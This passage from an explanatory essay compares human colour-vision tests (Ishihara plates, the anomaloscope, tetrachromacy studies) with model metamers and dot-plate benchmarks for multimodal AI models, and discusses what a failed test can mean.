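Zhang's paper cites a mathematical result that supports this reading. A transformer (the standard design for language models) of fixed depth can solve only a limited class of problems in one pass, but it can solve a much larger class if it writes intermediate steps. Zhang calls such steps a way of working around the limitation and excludes them to study the "pure" model. This is a reasonable way to look for structure, just as a brief flash is a reasonable way to isolate a hemisphere. But it can't show how well the model calculates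 when it can write its steps, just as the flash can't show how a patient manages at home.

The evidence from inside the models is limited too. Zhang relies on t-SNE to show that explaining and executing use separate pathways. This method plots each list of thousands of numbers as a point on a flat map. Close neighbours in the original data tend to stay close on the map, but the distances between groups can be misleading. Explanations and sums could also form separate groups just because they contain different words. Zhang acknowledges that the maps may miss relevant structure and that the experiments covered only a few model families.

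In a stronger test, researchers would identify the internal activity that represents the procedure, alter it, and check whether the calculation changes. If it did, the representation and the calculation would be connected. Researchers could also train the same model on many examples in which written instructions lead to correct calculations, then test it on new procedures without letting it write out the steps. Success would point to a gap in training, while a failure that disappeared only after a change in architecture would support Zhang.

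Zhang predicts that the problem will persist in larger models and new model families unless their architecture changes fundamentally. McLeish and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, greatly improved simple numerical reasoning by changing how numbers are represented at the input. That suggests a structural weakness in how models take in digits, which is a different fault from a broken link between explaining and doing.

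## Colour-vision tests: stimuli on which two visual systems disagree

Colour blindness is a much more common hidden difference than a split brain. About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have trouble telling some reds from some greens. The chemist John Dalton realised only as an adult that he was colour-blind. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* identifies his 1798 account as the first scientific paper on the condition. Later researchers built tests from colours that people with one type of colour vision can distinguish and people with another can't. The same idea works for artificial vision.

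### Why colour blindness goes unnoticed

People can't compare their experiences of colour directly, so they compare names. A colour-blind child learns from other people, as any child does, that tomatoes are called red and grass is called green. He can often work out the name from cues other than hue. A ripe tomato may differ from an unripe one in brightness, the red lamp is at the top of a traffic light, and someone usually mentions the colour of a car.

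These clues work well. *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies* reports that people with a mild deficiency, and even people with only two working types of colour receptor, can often name colours much as others do. Naming the colours of familiar things is therefore a poor test, because nearly everyone passes. Asking a split-brain patient to name an object in plain view is a poor test for the same reason.

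### How the eye reduces light to three numbers

Light is a mixture of wavelengths, and the eye keeps very little information about the mixture. Its colour receptors, called cones, come in three types, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each type reduces the whole spectrum to one number:

cone response = sum over all wavelengths of (amount of light × sensitivity of the cone)

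A cone can respond equally to dim light near the wavelength it is most sensitive to and bright light far from that wavelength. Two lights with different spectra look the same if they produce the same responses in all three types of cone. Such lights are metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a given perceptual system can't tell apart. Screens rely on metamers when they show yellow by mixing red and green light.

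Suppose two lights produce these responses, in arbitrary units:

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First light | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Second light | 60 | 20 | 10 |

To most people the second light looks redder, because it stimulates the long-wavelength cones equally but the medium-wavelength cones only half as much. Someone without medium-wavelength cones has the same responses to both lights, 60 and 10, so they are metamers for him. Someone without long-wavelength cones can still tell them apart, because his responses are 40 and 10 to the first light and 20 and 10 to the second. To detect this second deficiency, a tester needs a different pair, such as (60, 40, 10) and (30, 40, 10).

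Most colour-deficient people have a milder condition called anomalous trichromacy. They have three types of cone, but the long and medium types are most sensitive to wavelengths only 1 to 12 nanometres apart, instead of the usual 25 or so. If a shifted medium cone responded to the two lights with 55 and 50 (invented figures), the difference would shrink from 20 to 5. The person might notice it when comparing the lights carefully but miss it at a glance.

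### Ishihara plates

Shinobu Ishihara published his colour-vision test in 1917. Each plate is a disc of coloured dots, some of which form a number. If all the dots were printed with the same ink strength, a colour-blind person might read the number from a slight difference in brightness. Ishihara prevented this by varying the brightness of the dots at random.

To see why this works, suppose the background dots have the colour of the first light in the example and the digit's dots have the colour of the second. Each dot is at either full or half brightness.

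| Dot | All three cone types | Without medium cones | Medium ÷ long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, full brightness | 60, 40, 10 | 60, 10 | 0.67 |
| Background, half brightness | 30, 20, 5 | 30, 5 | 0.67 |
| Digit, full brightness | 60, 20, 10 | 60, 10 | 0.33 |
| Digit, half brightness | 30, 10, 5 | 30, 5 | 0.33 |

The ratio of the medium-cone response to the long-cone response changes only at the edge of the digit, and a person with all three cone types can use this change to find the digit. For a person without medium cones, the dots vary between the same two levels everywhere, so nothing marks the digit. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026), a study of statistical maps, describes the general principle that the deficiency collapses the colour channel carrying the signal into the one carrying the noise.

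People with colour deficiency see a different number on some plates. On one well-known plate, most people read 74 and people with red-green deficiency usually read 21. An answer of 21 is better evidence of the deficiency than no answer, because poor eyesight or inattention would rarely produce it.

Hidden-digit plates reverse the usual result. Suppose the short-wavelength response is 14 for the digit's dots and 10 for the background, while the medium response is randomly 40 or 20 across the whole plate. The strong red-green variation distracts most people from the small difference that forms the digit. Someone without medium cones doesn't see that variation, so he may read the digit more easily. The two kinds of plate together provide a double dissociation, because a person who misses the ordinary digits but reads the hidden ones can't simply have weak eyesight.

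*Contrast Sensitivity and Colour Vision Tests for Early Detection and Monitoring* describes a procedure in which the patient holds the book 75 cm away in simulated daylight and has at most three seconds per plate. Reading 17 or more of the first 21 plates correctly counts as normal.

A test's sensitivity is the share of colour-deficient people it detects, and its specificity is the share of people with normal colour vision who pass. *Colour vision restrictions for driving*, a review of regulations, instead gives the Ishihara test's positive predictive value as 83%, so 83 of every 100 people who fail are colour-deficient. It also cites a comparison of editions in which some people with severe deficiencies passed the 14-plate and 24-plate versions with two or fewer errors. These people made up 6.7% of those with a medium-cone deficiency and 1.6% of those with a long-cone deficiency.

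The predictive value of a failed test depends on how common colour deficiency is among the people tested. *Color-discrimination threshold determination using pseudoisochromatic test plates* reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.62% for another set of dot plates. At those rates, if 80 of 1,000 men were colour-deficient, all 80 would fail, along with 3 or 4 of the other 920, so 96% of the failures would be correct. If 5 of 1,000 women were colour-deficient, all 5 would fail, along with about 4 of the others, so only 57% of the failures would be correct.

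### The anomaloscope

The plates are quick to use, but the number of errors is a poor guide to how severe a deficiency is. The anomaloscope measures this better by asking for a match. According to *Variability of Rayleigh and Moreland test results using anomaloscope in young adults*, one half of the field is yellow light of 589 nanometres, whose brightness the person can adjust. The other half is a mixture of red (666) and green (549) in adjustable proportions. The short-wavelength cones barely respond to any of these lights, so the match depends on the other two types. Here are some invented responses:

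| One unit of light | Long | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 1 |
| Green | 4 | 5 |
| Yellow | 10 | 6 |

One unit of red plus one of green gives responses of 10 in the long cones and 6 in the medium cones, so most people accept this mixture as a match for one unit of yellow. A mixture of 1.5 units of red and 0.25 of green gives 10 and 2.75, which looks too red to them. Someone without medium cones accepts both mixtures, and can match every mixture from pure red to pure green by changing the brightness of the yellow.

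People with anomalous trichromacy usually accept a narrower range of mixtures, centred on an unusual one. For example, people whose long-wavelength cones have shifted towards the medium type need more red, because those cones respond weakly to red. The examiner therefore records the midpoint and width of the range.

*Colour vision restrictions for driving* cites one study in which the anomaloscope had a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. That figure needs some caution because researchers generally treat the anomaloscope as the standard for judging other colour tests, which makes its own mistakes hard to find. *Comparison of Heidelberg Multi-Color Anomaloskop with NEITZ anomaloscope OT-II* mentions people who had normal results on the anomaloscope but abnormal results on plates. The anomaloscope is expensive and hard to operate, so clinics mostly screen with plates.

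### The search for a fourth type of cone

Some women may have better colour vision than the tests can show. The genes for the long and medium cones are on the X chromosome, and a woman can inherit the usual genes on one X and an altered one on the other. Each cone uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so her eyes contain four types of cone. In *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010) estimated that about 12% of women carry such a gene, and investigated whether they can use the signal from the fourth type of cone.

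An Ishihara plate can't show whether a woman has four working cone types, because she would read the same digits as anyone with normal colour vision. Researchers testing for the fourth type needed colours that match for the usual three but differ for the fourth. People with normal colour vision can't see that difference, so the researchers had to calculate the colours. They found participants through children with anomalous trichromacy, whose mothers are necessarily carriers, and recruited 24 carriers of the medium-cone form, 7 of the long-cone form and 22 people for comparison.

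In an ordinary anomaloscope test, the result depends partly on how strict a person is about calling two colours the same. Jordan and colleagues therefore used a task with a correct answer. Participants saw three 150-millisecond flashes, two of pure orange light and one of a red-green mixture, and had to pick the odd one out. The researchers tested each combination of 10 mixtures and 9 brightness levels three times. They covered the edge of the light with flickering visual noise and played white noise through headphones so that participants could not identify the mixture from stray colour at the edge or the sound of the shutters.

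A person with three cone types has to guess when the mixture matches the orange. Of the 18 medium-cone carriers who took this test, only one, known as cDa29, made no errors. She was faster than the others and performed as well two months later. If someone had to guess on just ten of the 270 trials, the chance of getting them all right would be (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. cDa29 had refused every match on the anomaloscope but had read the Ishihara plates without error, so the plates did not reveal that she was unusual.

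The second test used 15 discs painted with two pairs of pigments. The researchers measured the light from each disc, multiplied it by cone sensitivities, and chose discs from the two sets that should look the same to people with normal colour vision but different to people with the medium-cone form of anomalous trichromacy. *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers* (Bosten, Robinson and colleagues, 2005) had introduced the method.

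Participants rated how different each pair of discs looked, and a statistical method turned the ratings into a map with similar discs close together. None of the 16 people in the comparison group separated the two sets of discs, but 6 of 10 colour-deficient sons and 4 of 9 carriers did. Of those four carriers, only cDa29 had also passed the flash test.

One in 24 is a rough estimate of how common this ability is among carriers, since six of the 24 didn't take the flash test. The genetic results show that having four cone types isn't enough to produce it, so a tester who only counted receptors would have wrongly credited every carrier with four-dimensional vision. The sensitivity peaks of cDa29's altered cones and her long-wavelength cones were about 12 nanometres apart, but another carrier with a gap of 11 nanometres showed no unusual ability on either test. *What we can learn from nature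 to restore human vision* suggests that most carriers' brains don't turn the extra signal into a usable dimension of colour.

### Metamers for artificial networks

An artificial network also discards information at each stage of processing, and researchers can read the numbers it keeps. They can therefore calculate metamers for a network much as Jordan and colleagues calculated their discs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for networks that recognise images or spoken words:

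1. They gave the network a natural image and recorded its activations (the numbers it computes) at one stage.
2. They started a second image as random noise.
3. They adjusted the noise image step by step to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones, leaving the network unchanged.
4. They checked that the activations matched far better than those of two random images, and that the network gave both images the same label.

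The quantity they reduced was the distance between the two lists of activations, A and A′, relative to the size of the first:

difference = ‖A − A′‖ ÷ ‖A‖

Suppose an image has three pixels and a stage of the network keeps two numbers, the sum of the first two pixels and the value of the third. The natural image (5, 3, 2) gives 8 and 2. A noise image of (0, 4, 6) gives 4 and 6. The procedure raises the noise image's first two pixels by 2 each and lowers its third by 4, which produces (2, 6, 2). That image also gives 8 and 2, so no later stage can distinguish it from the natural image.

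Recognition requires discarding information, since a cat is still a cat in different lighting. Feather and colleagues tested whether networks discard the same information as people by asking people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories. They didn't ask whether a metamer looked identical to the original, because people can see many differences that don't matter for recognising an object, and nearly any network would fail that test.

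People could recognise many metamers from early stages, but those from late stages often looked like noise, even though the network still gave them the original label. Speech metamers and metamers from networks trained without labels had the same problem. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, helped most but didn't fully remove the difference between people and networks.

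Other networks tended to have trouble with the same metamers as people did. This suggests that some of the differences each network ignores are specific to that network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) later supported this by reporting that images matched to several networks at once could be recognisable even when they came from late stages.

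These images are very unlike anything a network would normally receive, so the results don't show that it will mislabel ordinary photographs. A network that passed wouldn't necessarily see as people do, either. Feather and colleagues present recognisable metamers as only a necessary condition for that. The method also requires access to a network's activations, which outside testers don't have for most commercial models. But some of the networks in the study were trained on images and their captions with CLIP, a method that has supplied many multimodal models with their image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Josh McDermott, the senior author, told MIT News that the test should join the "battery of tests" for models.

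### Plates and coloured caps for multimodal models

An anomaloscope test would be pointless for a model that takes ordinary image files. These files store an amount of red, green and blue for each pixel, so they record pure yellow light and a matching red-green mixture as nearly the same numbers. Researchers have used dot plates and coloured caps instead.

*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 500 generated plates showing numbers from 0 to 99. As a control, it showed only the dots that formed the number, without the background. *HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) used two-digit numbers, with plain white digits on black as the control. The table gives the percentage of numbers that people and some of the models read correctly.

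| Test-taker | Study | Dot plates | Control images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ling | 30.8 | 96.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ling | 1.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Ling | 3.6 | 91.6 |
| People (20 images) | Ling | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grover | 33.6 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grover | 0.4 | 100 |
| People | Grover | 99.4 | Not tested |

When Grover and colleagues used letters as well as digits, GPT-4.1 read 3% of the plates and people read 93%. The models could read ordinary characters, so the failure had something to do with the dots. This doesn't show that the models were colour-blind, because the characters differed from the background in brightness as well as hue, and Grover and colleagues say they weren't testing for that.

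They suspect a limitation in the models' architecture. Their main evidence is that ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, read 96.5% of the numbers after training on 2,000 plates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small multimodal model, read none after training on 500. The ResNet result shows that the plates contain enough information to read the numbers. The Gemma result is weaker evidence, because the model had a quarter as many examples and went through them 3 times instead of 30. Training on the plates also cut its accuracy on plain characters from 80% to zero, which suggests that something went wrong with the training itself.

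Newer models do well on a colour test without dots. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol the Farnsworth D-15 test, which involves arranging 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Colour-blind people put some caps next to others from the far side of the colour circle, and the direction of these jumps shows which type of cone is missing. All three models arranged the caps like people with normal colour vision.

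Chen then altered the caps to look as they would to people with each of three types of colour blindness. The models produced the jumps expected for that type in 54 to 59 of 60 arrangements. Telling a model that it was colour-blind, without altering the caps, worked much less well: Claude was correct on 44 of 60, Gemini on 37 and GPT-6-Sol on 13, while a simple textbook rule is correct on all 60. When the prompt specified missing long-wavelength cones, Claude and Gemini usually gave the order for missing medium-wavelength cones. The models evidently receive usable information about hue, and describing colour blindness to them doesn't remove it.

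Chen didn't use dot plates, so the cap results don't show whether these models would also read hidden numbers. Still, the results make it unwise to quote the 2025 plate scores as describing current models.

### What a failed plate can mean

A plate combines several demands. The model has to register the colours, group the dots into a shape, recognise the number and give a usable answer. A tester can change one of these at a time:

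| Change to the test | What success after the change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Show two large patches in the plate's colours and ask whether they differ | The model can tell the colours apart |
| Make the digit differ in brightness instead of hue, keeping the dots | The model can group dots, so the problem is specific to hue |
| Shrink or blur the plate | Fine detail in the dots was getting in the way |
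| Show the digit in one solid colour | The model can read the number and answer properly |

In Grover and colleagues' study, reducing the plates from 900 pixels across to 300 raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34% to 49%, and its smaller version's from 18% to 39%. They call this a "squinting effect", because shrinking the image blurs the dots together but leaves the shape of the digit. Many encoders divide an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. The dots in the original plates were 8 to 30 pixels across, so one patch might contain only part of a dot. After shrinking, it would cover several. But the two other models in this comparison scored 1% or less at every size, so resolution can't fully explain why models fail these tests.

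The encoder may also have lost the difference between the colours. *ColorFoil* (Samin, Ahmed and Rafee, 2024) found that CLIP-based models struggled with colours that look distinct to people. Alternatively, the language model may not use information that the encoder keeps, as Huang and colleagues argued happens with the lengths and directions of lines. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a simple classifier to read the number from the encoder's output. If it succeeded on new plates, the encoder would have kept the information. Asking the model about colour blindness wouldn't separate them. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025), nearly all the models could describe the Ishihara test and define the main deficiencies, and the study attributes their failures to vision.

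The form of the question matters too. Ling and colleagues also asked models whether a plate contained a particular number. Qwen2-VL 72B answered yes for 96.6% of the correct numbers but also for 92.4% of the wrong ones, while Claude 3 Haiku answered no to almost everything. Subtracting the yes rate for wrong numbers from the yes rate for correct ones gives a fairer comparison of what the models could see. The difference is 4 points for Qwen and 49 for GPT-4o.

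Finally, a model may recognise a famous plate and answer from memory, a form of contamination. Some models in Grover and colleagues' study identified the image as an Ishihara test without attempting to read it. The plate that shows 74 is widespread online, often with a caption saying that colour-blind people see 21, so a model could give either answer without using the dots. Newly generated plates avoid this problem. A tester can also recolour the familiar plate so that its dots form 26. A model that still answers 74 is probably relying on memory.
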